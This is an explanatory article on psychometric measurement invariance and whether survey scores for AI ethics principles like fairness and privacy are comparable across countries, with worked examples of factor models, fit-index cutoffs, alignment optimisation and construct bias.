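# Do AI ethics principles measure the same thing across cultures and populations?

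## Where the categories come from and what it means to measure them

AI ethics principles are named values, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, that governments, companies and professional bodies have published as standards for building and using artificial intelligence. Researchers also ask people in different countries or jobs how much each principle matters, and compare the scores. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on the people who build AI, describes a comparison in which the US public gave transparency, accountability and privacy more priority than practitioners did. Findings like this could guide regulators, or developers who want their systems to serve people with differing values, but they are sound only if a score for "fairness" measures the same thing in every group. Psychometrics, the study of how to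 measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, has methods for checking that.

A survey in Germany and the United States shows why the check matters. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate from 1 to 7 how important four features were when choosing AI-enabled services. One feature was an effort to find and reduce bias, "ensuring fairness and equity in treatment and decision-making" across groups of people. Americans rated it 5.54 on average, and Germans rated it 4.75.

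Americans may care more about fair AI, but other differences could also explain the gap in ratings. The German wording may have a slightly different meaning from the English, and Americans may pick higher numbers in general. The two samples also came from different survey companies, which balanced the American sample by party affiliation and the German one by region. Finally, the question was about choosing AI services, and 26.8% of the Germans never used AI, compared with 10.8% of the Americans. Someone who never chooses such a service might give every criterion a middling number, however strongly they feel about discrimination.

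Americans also gave higher scores on the other three ratings, which covered accuracy (by 0.88 points), safety (by 0.36) and AI that portrays an aspirational view of society (by 0.12). Subtracting each country's average across all four ratings shrinks the fairness gap from 0.79 to about 0.25, but if Americans really do want more from AI on most counts, this removes a real difference. A habit of choosing high numbers should also have raised the aspirational rating about as much as the others, and it did not. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch favour an explanation by involvement, since the gap between the countries narrows among people who use AI more, but bored non-users would explain that pattern just as well. The comparison needs measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same concern for fairness give the same distribution of answers whichever country they live in, and a single question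 per principle cannot test for it.

### Categories made from documents

The categories come from a comparison of documents that set out AI principles. In early 2018, new sets of principles seemed to be coming out every other day, Jessica Fjeld recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). The same vocabulary recurred across documents, but "how similar was it really?" Fjeld and colleagues at the centre, a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society, identified eight themes in 36 documents: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, the professional responsibility of developers, human control over technology, and the promotion of human values.

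The list that survey researchers can most easily borrow is a little older and longer. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents from link collections, web searches and reference lists. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the codes under headings drawn from the philosophical literature on ethics. They arrived at thirteen categories, then folded two into others with close meanings, leaving eleven.

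| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Codes grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and others |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress and others |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution, bodily or mental integrity and others |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
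| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination, empowerment and others |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

These categories summarize what institutions wrote. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents, no African or South American country issued any on its own, and the search covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents using the same principle interpreted it differently. The procedure did not measure anyone's attitudes. Redress and diversity share a heading because two researchers trained in ethics judged that they belong together. Only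 data from people could show whether a person who wants the right to appeal against an automated decision also tends to want diverse training data.

*Ethics of AI*, by Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), reviewed 27 academic studies and grouped the principles differently, extracting 21. It lists fairness (14 studies) and justice (7) separately, and also separates explainability from transparency and responsibility from accountability. Jobin and colleagues had merged all three pairs. Both groupings are reasonable ways to organize principles, but a survey researcher who adopts one also adopts a hypothesis about how many distinct attitudes people have, usually without meaning to.

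Opinion researchers turn the categories into survey questions in several ways. Some write several questions about one principle and combine the answers into a scale or a profile. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), for example, presents a bilingual questionnaire for Bangladesh, built on everyday scenarios and answered mainly by university students. Others ask for one rating per principle, as in the German–American survey, or turn each principle into a feature of a product. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in four countries choose repeatedly between two imaginary AI systems, each described by four of Jobin's eleven principles. Participants read "designed to be fair in operation" for justice and fairness, a heading that covers some sixteen codes. Carroll and colleagues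 acknowledge this compromise, which is necessary because a choice task has no room for fuller descriptions.

In interview studies and open survey questions, by contrast, people first answer in their own words. Human or machine coders then attach labels such as "privacy" to the answers, using a codebook that lists the categories and the rules for applying them. The respondent may never have heard of the category. Any mismatch between what the person meant and what the label implies arises during coding.

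### From a principle to a score

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the vocabulary of measurement from the social sciences into computer science. They argue that people in computer science tend to confuse an attribute with the number used to represent it. A construct is an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as concern for privacy. An item is a question or statement that a respondent answers, such as "Companies should ask before training AI on my messages." A person may agree with that item because they care about privacy, because they dislike large companies, or because agreeing is polite, so the construct is at best one influence on the answer.

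A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. If someone rates the importance of transparency at 6 in March and at 2 in April, and nothing has happened to change their mind, the rating is unreliable. When a measure has several items, researchers can also check whether the answers to them correlate, commonly with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the correlations get stronger. Carroll and colleagues measured general attitude to AI with four items and AI literacy with three, and alpha was above 0.8 for both. Their experiment presented each ethical principle as one short phrase, so there is no alpha for the principles themselves.

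A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree. The evidence comes in several kinds.

Content validity is the extent to which the items cover the construct. The fairness item in the German–American survey covers bias between groups but leaves out, for instance, the chance to challenge a decision. A more basic problem is that people disagree about what fairness includes. Journalists found that COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. When the groups' actual reoffending rates differ, such a system cannot in general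 satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a dispute about values, because the two standards express different ideas of what fairness is, and they ask researchers at least to state which idea they are measuring. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, likewise found no consistent definition of fairness in work on automated decisions.

Convergent evidence comes from agreement with another measure of the same construct. For example, a new accountability questionnaire should rank people in roughly the same order as an established one. This agreement supports the new questionnaire only if the established one is valid. Two questionnaires with phrases taken from the same guideline documents will probably agree, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either measures accountability.

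Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of two supposedly different constructs can be distinguished. If everyone's score on transparency closely matches their score on accountability, the survey may be measuring a single attitude under two names, perhaps a general wish to see AI companies kept in check. Discriminant validity is the most important test for a borrowed list of principles, because nobody drew up the list by studying which attitudes are distinct.

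Finally, a construct should relate to other variables in expected ways, a pattern psychologists call a nomological network. People who score high on privacy concern should share less data when sharing is optional, and their scores might rise after a well-publicised leak. If the scores predict data sharing in one country but not in another, the measure may be faulty in the second country. But the law there may instead leave people little choice about what they share, so researchers should investigate before discarding the scale.

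### Do attitudes cause the answers, or do the answers make up the index?

Most of these checks, and alpha in particular, take for granted that one underlying attitude produces the answers. Psychometricians call a measure of this kind reflective. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, writes the model as

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the answer to item i on a standardised scale, η (eta) is the construct, λᵢ is the loading, or how much the expected answer changes when the construct rises by one unit, and εᵢ is everything else that affects that answer. If concern for privacy rises, all the privacy items should rise with it, each in proportion to its loading. The items are more or less interchangeable symptoms, and dropping one costs some precision but does not change the subject.

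In a formative measure the arrow points the other way:

η = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + … + ε

In a formative index, the weighted answers add up to the construct. Income and education, for example, are both parts of socioeconomic status, but income can rise without any change in education. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) point out that formative indicators define the construct and need not agree with one another. A low alpha is therefore not a defect in such an index. Leaving out an indicator is serious because it removes part of what the index means.

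A good fit to a one-factor model does not establish that a measure is reflective (a factor is the statistical stand-in for a construct). VanderWeele shows that the model describes how the answers correlate, and that those correlations are equally compatible with a factor that has effects in the world and with one that has none, where only the separate items have effects. One of his examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. If a single "satisfaction" affected how long people live, every item should be associated with mortality in proportion to its loading on the factor. Four are, but the fifth, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives over, shows effectively no association.

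If a researcher built a measure of "support for responsible AI" from one question each on fairness, privacy, safety and the rest, the reflective reading would be that people have a general attitude of that name and that it drives every answer. The German–American data allow a rough version of VanderWeele's test. If one attitude lay behind the four ratings, anything that worked by raising it would raise them all in the same fixed proportions. In the regressions of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people who used AI more gave especially high ratings to the aspirational feature (a coefficient of 0.21, against 0.14 for reducing bias). Supporters of free speech gave higher ratings to accuracy (0.18) but rated the aspirational feature about the same as other people did (0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero). These are correlations among four single items, and free-speech views may affect some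 answers directly, but the pattern doesn't look like the result of one attitude behind every answer.

The formative reading seems better for a score that spans principles. A news story about leaked medical records would plausibly raise concern for privacy without changing concern for sustainability, and that would not mean the questionnaire was faulty. The reflective reading is more believable for several questions about a single principle, and tests of invariance are also most useful there.

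Treating the total as an index requires someone to choose the parts and their weights. A country could rank first on an index built from Jobin's eleven principles and third on one built from Fjeld's eight themes, even if no one's opinions changed. VanderWeele considers a plain average acceptable as an outcome when the people who use it value each component equally. Surveys of AI principles can hardly assume this, because their purpose is to find out how much weight people in different countries give to, say, privacy against solidarity.

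## How measurement invariance is tested, step by step

Psychometricians write measurement invariance, the requirement that equally concerned people give the same distribution of answers in every country, as a formula:

P(X | η, g) = P(X | η)

X is a person's answer, η is the construct (here, concern for fair AI) and g is the person's group, such as a country. Under invariance, countries can still differ in how concerned their people are. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes scores comparable without making them equal. When invariance fails, two countries' average scores may not show whether their people differ in concern.

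Researchers test this condition through a model of how η produces the answers. The usual choice is the factor model from the previous section, with an intercept and a label for the group:

Xᵢ = νᵢᵍ + λᵢᵍη + εᵢᵍ

The raised g marks the group and is not a power. The intercept νᵢᵍ (nu) is the answer to item i that a researcher would expect in group g from someone whose factor score is zero. As before, λᵢᵍ is the loading and εᵢᵍ is the error. Averaging over everyone in a group removes the error:

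μᵢᵍ = νᵢᵍ + λᵢᵍαᵍ

Here μ is the group's average answer and α is its mean on the factor. The German and American fairness ratings could differ because of α (concern itself), ν or λ. One item gives only one equation with three unknowns for each country, so it cannot separate them, but several items can under certain assumptions.

### The four levels

Researchers test the model in stages. At each stage they require more of its parameters to be the same in every group, and check whether the model still fits the data. The table follows Leitgöb and colleagues.

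| Level | Same in every group | Comparisons it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure only, no scores |
| Metric | The above, and loadings | Covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients |
| Scalar | The above, and intercepts | The above, and factor means |
| Strict | The above, and error variances | The same as scalar |

As an example, an invented fairness scale has answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The first item is "Banks should not use AI that treats women worse than men," the second is "Companies should check their AI for bias against minorities," and the third is "People should be able to appeal against a decision made by AI."

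Configural invariance would fail if the items did not group into the same factors in every population. Jobin and colleagues put redress and non-discrimination under one heading, and a longer scale might have three items on each. In one country, people who want bias checks may also want appeals, so one factor accounts for all six answers. In another, the two sets of answers may hardly correlate, so it takes two factors to account for them. A total fairness score in the second country would then mix two attitudes. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* gives two possible explanations for such a failure: the groups have different constructs, or different items measure the same construct in each group.

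Metric invariance would fail if the appeal item belonged to the fairness factor in both countries but was much more weakly related to it in one, perhaps because people there answer it mainly according to how much they trust officials. The scale as a whole would then be less sensitive to concern for fairness in that country, so a researcher could not compare how strongly that concern is related to, say, age or education in the two countries.

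Scalar invariance would fail if, for example, the translated word for "appeal" suggested a lawsuit, and everyone in that country therefore agreed slightly less with the third item than equally concerned people elsewhere. The country's average score would be lower even though its people were no less concerned.

Strict invariance would fail if a clumsy translation made answers vary more widely around the same expected value. This extra variation violates the definition at the start of this section, which covers the whole distribution of answers, but it doesn't change the factor means. Most applied studies don't test for strict invariance, according to Leitgöb and colleagues. It still matters to researchers who correlate raw averages, because extra noise in one country weakens every correlation there.

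### Two countries and three items

To see how large the errors can be, suppose Countries A and B both have a mean of zero on the fairness factor, and every item has a loading of 0.8 in both. In Country A, all three intercepts are 3.8. In Country B, the first two are also 3.8, but the translation lowers the appeal item's intercept to 3.2.

| Item | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Loading in both |
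|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of women | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Bias checks | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Right to appeal | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Average answer when the factor mean is 0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | |

The averages differ by 0.2 points, although the two populations are equally concerned about fairness. A significance test would not reveal the mistake. With 1,500 respondents in each country and a standard deviation of about 0.9, the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.03, so the false difference would appear highly significant, and even more so with a larger sample.

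The next example restores the intercept to 3.8 and lowers the loading of the appeal item in Country B from 0.8 to 0.2. If concern rises by one unit, the average answer rises by 0.8 in Country A but by (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6 in Country B. A public campaign that raised concern equally in both countries would look a quarter less effective in Country B.

An unequal loading also distorts means, in a direction that depends on the level of concern. If both countries had a factor mean of 1, their averages would be 4.6 in A and 4.4 in B. If both had a factor mean of −1, the averages would be 3.0 in A and 3.2 in B. The same faulty item can therefore make B look less concerned than A when concern is high and more concerned when it is low. No fixed correction to B's scores would remove this distortion, so researchers test loadings before intercepts.

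### How good a fit is good enough

Estimated loadings never match exactly across groups, so a researcher has to decide how much worse the model may fit when they are constrained to be equal. The traditional criterion is chi-square (χ²), which measures the distance between the means and covariances in the data and those that the model implies. Adding constraints raises chi-square, and if it rises by more than chance would explain for that number of constraints, the researcher rejects invariance.

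Chi-square also grows with the sample, so in a big survey researchers may reject invariance over differences too small to matter. *IRT studies of many groups* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2014) compares 29,449 students in 14 countries. Requiring equal loadings across the countries raised chi-square by 1,331 for 208 constraints, which the paper attributes partly to the size of the samples.

Most researchers therefore look at other indices as well. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

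CFI = 1 − (χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript m stands for the model and 0 for the baseline, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of ways the data could contradict each. The best possible CFI is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. Researchers judge invariance by how much each index worsens from one level to the next.

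The best-known limit is a fall in CFI of 0.01, from a 2002 study in which Cheung and Rensvold simulated surveys of two groups and examined how 20 fit indices responded to constraints. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less common indices, because it did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Another much-cited set of limits comes from simulations by the psychologist Fang Fang Chen in 2007, but later papers report them differently. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* cites Chen for a limit of 0.015 on the rise in RMSEA, while *Scale length does matter* cites Chen for 0.01.

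A difference that small can decide the result. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI in nine countries, first as one factor and then as two.

| Model | Fall in CFI at metric step | Fall in CFI at scalar step | Rise in RMSEA at scalar step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Two factors | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

The one-factor version fails scalar invariance under the 0.01 rule for CFI and the two-factor version passes, so researchers could compare countries' means on the two factors but not on the single factor. But the one-factor version passes if researchers instead allow RMSEA to rise by up to 0.015, and fails if they allow only 0.01. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated non-invariant data and suggested a much stricter limit for CFI, a fall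 of 0.002, which both versions exceed. It would be wrong to treat "passed" or "failed" as a fact about the nine countries without knowing which model and limit the researchers chose, because the respondents' answers are the same in every case.

Nine groups is far more than the two in Cheung and Rensvold's simulation. In 2014 Rutkowski and Svetina tested the usual criteria on simulated data modelled on a large international survey. They found that many were unsuitable or needed adjusting, particularly when there were many groups. Sokolov (2019) worked out a looser limit by simulating data in which invariance held and measuring how far CFI fell by chance. His limit for equal loadings and thresholds (thresholds are the counterpart of intercepts for answers in categories) was a fall of 0.02, which both military scales would pass.

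These indices also sum up all the countries in one number, which is a weakness with many groups that a looser limit does not fix. If an item means something quite different in two countries but the same thing in forty others, the CFI may barely change. Leitgöb and colleagues note that some pairs of countries can fail the test even when the full set passes.

Small samples have the opposite problem to chi-square in large samples, because tests can miss real non-invariance. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports simulations with the 0.002 limit in which a sample of 400 had enough power to detect only large amounts of non-invariance, while 800 was adequate. Finding no evidence of non-invariance in a survey of 200 people per country is therefore very weak evidence of invariance.

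Researchers can instead simulate limits for their particular model and sample. *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* did this to judge its basic factor model but returned to the fixed limit of 0.01 for the invariance steps. Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers seldom test the configural model properly. That test seems to deserve priority, because if a one-factor model is wrong in both countries, it hardly matters whether its loadings are equal.

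### Repairs and what they assume

Full invariance rarely holds in survey data, as Leitgöb and colleagues say, usually because the intercepts differ between groups. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), loadings were generally equal across racial groups, but thresholds were not. Statisticians have developed several ways to proceed after such a failure, each of which replaces the assumption of full invariance with a weaker one.

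**Partial invariance.** Under a 1989 proposal, two items with equal loadings and intercepts across groups are enough to compare factor means, and the other items may differ. In the worked example, a researcher would let the appeal item have its own intercept in Country B and keep the other two items equal across countries. The estimated factor mean in B is then 0, which is correct. The raw averages are still 3.8 and 3.6, so this adjustment helps only researchers who compare factor means instead of raw averages.

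The researcher first has to find the faulty item. The common practice is to use modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if the model dropped one equality constraint. The researcher drops the constraint with the largest index, refits the model and repeats. Lai (2021) warns that this search may pick out an item that differs only by chance in the sample. Cheung (2025) also lists methods that compare items directly. There is some dispute over whether two sound items are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found they were not, and a detailed 2019 simulation in which partial invariance did as well as newer methods under various conditions.

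With many countries, the search becomes unmanageable. Muthén and Asparouhov point out that 50 countries make 1,225 pairs for every item. *The maximum likelihood alignment approach to testing for approximate measurement invariance* (Byrne and van de Vijver, 2017) describes an attempt with a family values scale that 5,482 students in 27 countries had answered. The exact tests flagged 108 parameters that did not fit.

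**Approximate Bayesian invariance** allows every loading and intercept to differ a little between groups. The researcher sets how much through a prior distribution, which encodes what they assume before seeing the data. A typical prior for the difference between two loadings has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), so the researcher expects about 95% of differences to fall between -0.2 and 0.2. As the variance shrinks, the model moves from requiring almost no invariance to requiring almost exact invariance.

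This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. It is unsuitable for the worked example because a gap of 0.6 in one intercept is six standard deviations from the mean of that prior. The model would pull the appeal item towards the others and distort the sound items to compensate. The choice of prior can also affect the order of the countries even when the model seems to fit, and the simulation studies that Leitgöb and colleagues review do not establish which variance to use.

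**Alignment optimisation**, which is unrelated to AI alignment, assumes that most parameters are the same across groups and a few differ a lot. This is the opposite of the Bayesian assumption. The software first fits the configural model, which leaves loadings and intercepts free in every country. That model cannot determine the factor means, because changes in a country's intercepts can offset any change in its mean without affecting the fit. Alignment optimisation then picks the means and variances that minimise non-invariance.

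In this worked example, the loadings are equal and Country A has a factor mean of 0. Country B's average answers are 3.8, 3.8 and 3.2, and each row below reproduces them exactly.

| Factor mean in B | Intercepts in B | Distance from A's intercepts | Sum of squared distances | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8, 3.8, 3.2 | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| −0.25 | 4.0, 4.0, 3.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.53 |
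| −0.75 | 4.4, 4.4, 3.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.72 | 1.55 |

Ordinary least squares would select the second row, which spreads the discrepancy over all three items and makes B look less concerned than it is. Alignment optimisation instead adds up roughly the square root of each distance. This penalises several medium-sized differences more than one large one, so the method selects the first row, which is correct.

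The method gets the right answer because most of the items were sound. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that if most items shift by the same amount, the method will identify the shifted items as invariant and the sound ones as faulty. If the translator had altered the first two items and left the appeal item intact, the third row would be correct, but the software would still select the first.

Muthén and Asparouhov suggest a rough limit of 25% non-invariant parameters, above which they recommend a simulation. They used alignment optimisation to compare 28 groups, made up of the same 14 countries taking a civic knowledge test in 1999 and 2009. Afterwards, 33% of thresholds and 11% of loadings were still non-invariant. The average, 22%, is within the limit, and their simulations recovered the factor means well. But those simulations generated data from the solution the method had already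 found, so they show only that the procedure would recover that solution if it were true.

Marsh, Parker and colleagues, who include both inventors of alignment optimisation, found in a simulation that the method estimated factor means more accurately than the scalar model, and especially more accurately than partial invariance with a stepwise search. But it cannot fix a bad configural model, because it does not change the model's fit. Rudnev, in a tutorial on the method, treats good configural fit as the first requirement. This makes Byrne and van de Vijver's result harder to trust. They report that alignment optimisation brought non-invariance in their 27 countries well within the acceptable range, but their earlier configural model of the same data had a CFI of only 0.837 (0.95 is a common standard).

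*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed answers to 12 questions about trust in scientists from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The data supported equal loadings across countries but not equal intercepts, and a partial-invariance model did not converge. Alignment optimisation gave usable results for two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. Ranking the countries by the aligned scores changed the position of 62 of the 68, by a median of three places and in one case by fifteen.

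Most of this movement came from dropping the other two factors. Yang and Ma also scored the countries on benevolence and openness without alignment optimisation, and dropping the other factors moved 62 countries by a median of three places. Aligning the scores then moved 36 countries by a median of one place, although one moved eleven. The overall order was therefore robust to the correction for unequal parameters, but individual countries' exact ranks were less stable. The larger problem is that the other two factors, half of the original construct, had no usable aligned scores.

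**Mixture models.** The methods above all look for one set of parameters that most countries share. But countries may instead form blocs, for instance by region or religion, that each understand the items differently. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that alignment optimisation and the Bayesian method would then take the largest bloc as the standard and treat the rest as outliers. In an AI ethics survey of twenty Western countries and five others, the Western reading of "fairness" would probably become the standard only because more countries shared it.

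Mixture multigroup factor analysis sorts countries, rather than individuals, into clusters with the same loadings, intercepts or both. Researchers can then compare factor means within a cluster but not between clusters. They have to choose the number of clusters. The current version also assumes that every cluster has the same number of factors, so it would work poorly if fairness were one attitude in some countries and two in others. Rudnev's Measurement Invariance Explorer, a simpler program, tests every pair of countries and draws a map of which ones are comparable.

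Rudnev advises researchers to use alignment optimisation when they believe a few parameters differ a lot, and the Bayesian method when they believe many differ slightly. The advice is sensible, but researchers rarely know which is true before they start. Running both and reporting whether the ranking of countries changes seems safer than guessing which one fits.

### Differential item functioning

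Specialists in educational testing arrived at the same problem from exam questions. They wanted to know whether a question was harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, and they call such a discrepancy differential item functioning. Their models belong to item response theory, which predicts the probability of each answer instead of an average. For a question with two possible answers, a common version is

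P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(η − b)])

The discrimination a corresponds to the loading and is how sharply the probability of a "yes" rises with the construct. The difficulty b is the level of the construct at which half of people say yes. In an exam, b is how hard the question is. In an attitude survey, it is how concerned about fairness someone must be to have a 50% chance of agreeing.

Suppose a is 1 in both countries, but b is 0 in Country A and 0.75 in Country B. Among people whose concern is at 0, half in A agree with the item, compared with about 32% in B. People in B are also less likely to agree at every other level of concern. Psychometricians call this *uniform* differential item functioning, and it corresponds to a failure of scalar invariance.

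If instead b is 0 in both countries but a is 1 in A and 0.25 in B, the gap changes direction. Among very concerned people (η = 2), 88% agree in A and 62% in B. Among the least concerned (η = −2), 12% agree in A and 38% in B. This is the *non-uniform* kind, and it corresponds to a failure of metric invariance.

The two traditions also share methods. Researchers can add country to a factor model as a predictor of the factor and, separately, of a single item. If country still predicts answers to the item after the model accounts for the factor, the item has uniform differential functioning. This method needs smaller samples than fitting a full model in every group, according to Leitgöb and colleagues. But the standard version assumes equal loadings, so a good fit does not show whether they are equal. Researchers have to add an interaction between country and the factor to test that.

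Item response models suit yes-or-no questions and scales with few options, where assuming a linear relationship between the construct and the answer makes little sense. With five or more options, many researchers treat the answers as continuous and use the ordinary factor model.

### What the data must contain

The researcher first needs several items per principle. With two items, a one-factor model has more unknowns than the data can determine unless the researcher adds assumptions. With three, as in the invented fairness scale, the model fits any set of covariances within each country perfectly, so the configural step cannot test whether one factor is right. The researcher can still test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across countries. Four items is the smallest number that allows a test at every level, and a few more leave room for one or two to fail.

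Each group also needs enough people. Muthén and Asparouhov report satisfactory results for 60 groups of 1,000, provided no more than 20% of the parameters were non-invariant. Rudnev tried alignment optimisation on World Values Survey questions about sexual morality from ten countries, where forcing the loadings to be equal had cut the CFI from 0.995 to 0.969. He then simulated the model with different sample sizes. Small samples gave good estimates of the countries' means but poor estimates of how much opinion varied within each country. This problem disappeared with 1,500 cases. Carroll and colleagues' experiment had only about 207 people per country, too few for a sensitive test even if it had used a full scale for every principle.

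The last requirement is an anchor, which is at least one item that the researcher assumes works the same way in every group. More data cannot replace this assumption, because different solutions can predict exactly the same answers. In the table of possible solutions above, this is true of a factor mean of 0 with a faulty appeal item and a factor mean of −0.75 with two other faulty items. The researcher needs another kind of evidence, such as a translator's judgement or interviews in which people explain what they took the question to mean.

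The problem is worse when every item shifts together. Suppose people in Country B are as concerned as people in Country A but generally choose lower numbers, so their averages on all three items are 3.2 instead of 3.8. The model with equal loadings and intercepts fits these data perfectly, with a factor mean of −0.75 in Country B. The data pass the test for scalar invariance, but the conclusion that people in Country B care less about fairness is false.

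## What words such as fairness and privacy mean in different societies

Tests of invariance apply only to the items a researcher included. The invented fairness scale covered equal treatment of women, bias checks and the right to appeal. Suppose most people in Country B also think fair AI should reserve a share of loans or jobs for groups that banks and employers used to shut out. The three items could still have equal loadings and intercepts in both countries. The data would then pass every test, but the score would leave out a large part of what people in Country B mean by fairness.

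Cross-cultural psychologists call this problem construct bias. It arises when a construct has different content in different groups, so the same questionnaire items cover it well in one place and badly in another. A standard example is filial piety, the virtue of being a good son or daughter. Western respondents tend to think of love and respect for their parents, while Chinese respondents also include supporting them in old age. A Western questionnaire would miss this support even if it were perfectly translated into Chinese.

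Poor translation can produce the same gap in scores. If a translator renders "appeal" with a word that suggests a lawsuit, a better word solves the problem, whereas construct bias remains even when every word is translated correctly. The gap may also reflect a real disagreement about how much a principle matters, which is what survey researchers usually hope to find. People in two countries might both take privacy to mean that companies need permission to use personal data, but those in one country might give it up more readily for a cheaper service.

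Translation problems and construct bias are hard to separate when a language has no word with the same range of meanings as the English one. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) lists equity, consistency, impartiality, honesty and reasonableness among the dozens of senses of "fairness" in English, and mentions researchers who claim that speakers of different languages cannot understand the concept consistently. That seems too strong, since a translator can use a whole sentence where a word is missing. But a survey that asks people to rate the single word "fairness" has no room for that sentence, so the translator has to decide which senses to drop.

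### Agreement on the name

Five principles each appeared in more than half of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues compared, but the guidelines differed on how to interpret a principle, why it matters, which issues and people it applies to, and how to put it into practice. On justice, for instance, some focused mainly on preventing bias, while others called for diversity or a right to challenge decisions.

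Critics suspect that the agreement comes from the vagueness of the principles. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) note in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* that people may agree that fairness is important even though the word does little to specify what is fair. Jobin's finding is about documents, so the differences might be between companies and regulators as much as between cultures, and the public may not share any of them.

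For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues held workshops in July and August 2024 with 30 ordinary people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Participants worked in groups of four to seven. Each group chose education, public services or the arts and imagined that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had become established in that field. The group mapped the consequences, agreed on a future it wanted, and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan. Researchers from each country coded their own groups' worksheets, and the three teams merged their codes into a common list.

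Accessibility had the strongest consensus of any requirement. Three of the five Nigerian groups, three of the four Japanese groups and all five German groups raised it. In education, every country's groups wanted AI to make knowledge accessible, but Nigerian participants mostly described getting better results from the existing school system despite its limitations, while Japanese and German participants described teaching tailored to each learner. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, summarise this as a contrast between output quality and personalisation, and report a similar range of meanings for "truthfulness" in their own data.

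Participants also differed over what would make AI accessible. Those in Japan and Germany emphasized teaching people to use it, while those in Nigeria emphasized affordable tools, better internet connections and teachers who knew the technology. A survey item such as "AI should be accessible to everyone" might well get high ratings in all three countries, but a developer could not tell from those ratings whether to build a version that runs on a cheap phone or to pay for training courses.

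This evidence is weaker than it looks. "Accessibility" was the researchers' label for clusters of notes, so the workshops do not show that participants used one word in several senses. The clusters also overlapped between countries. Groups in all three mentioned digital literacy, and both German and Nigerian groups mentioned cost and hardware. All five Nigerian groups chose education, compared with two of the five in Germany. Each workshop also began with local news stories about AI, which may have suggested some of the answers. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that their samples represent the three countries.

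### Fairness

The best-known argument that fairness means different things in different societies comes from India. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. Most research on fair machine learning at the time was about race and gender, and borrowed terms such as "equal opportunity" from American law. The interviewees also described discrimination by caste and religion, which relied on different clues to a person's background. A surname can reveal someone's caste, for example, but a postcode often reveals less than in the West, because slums and expensive houses may stand side by side.

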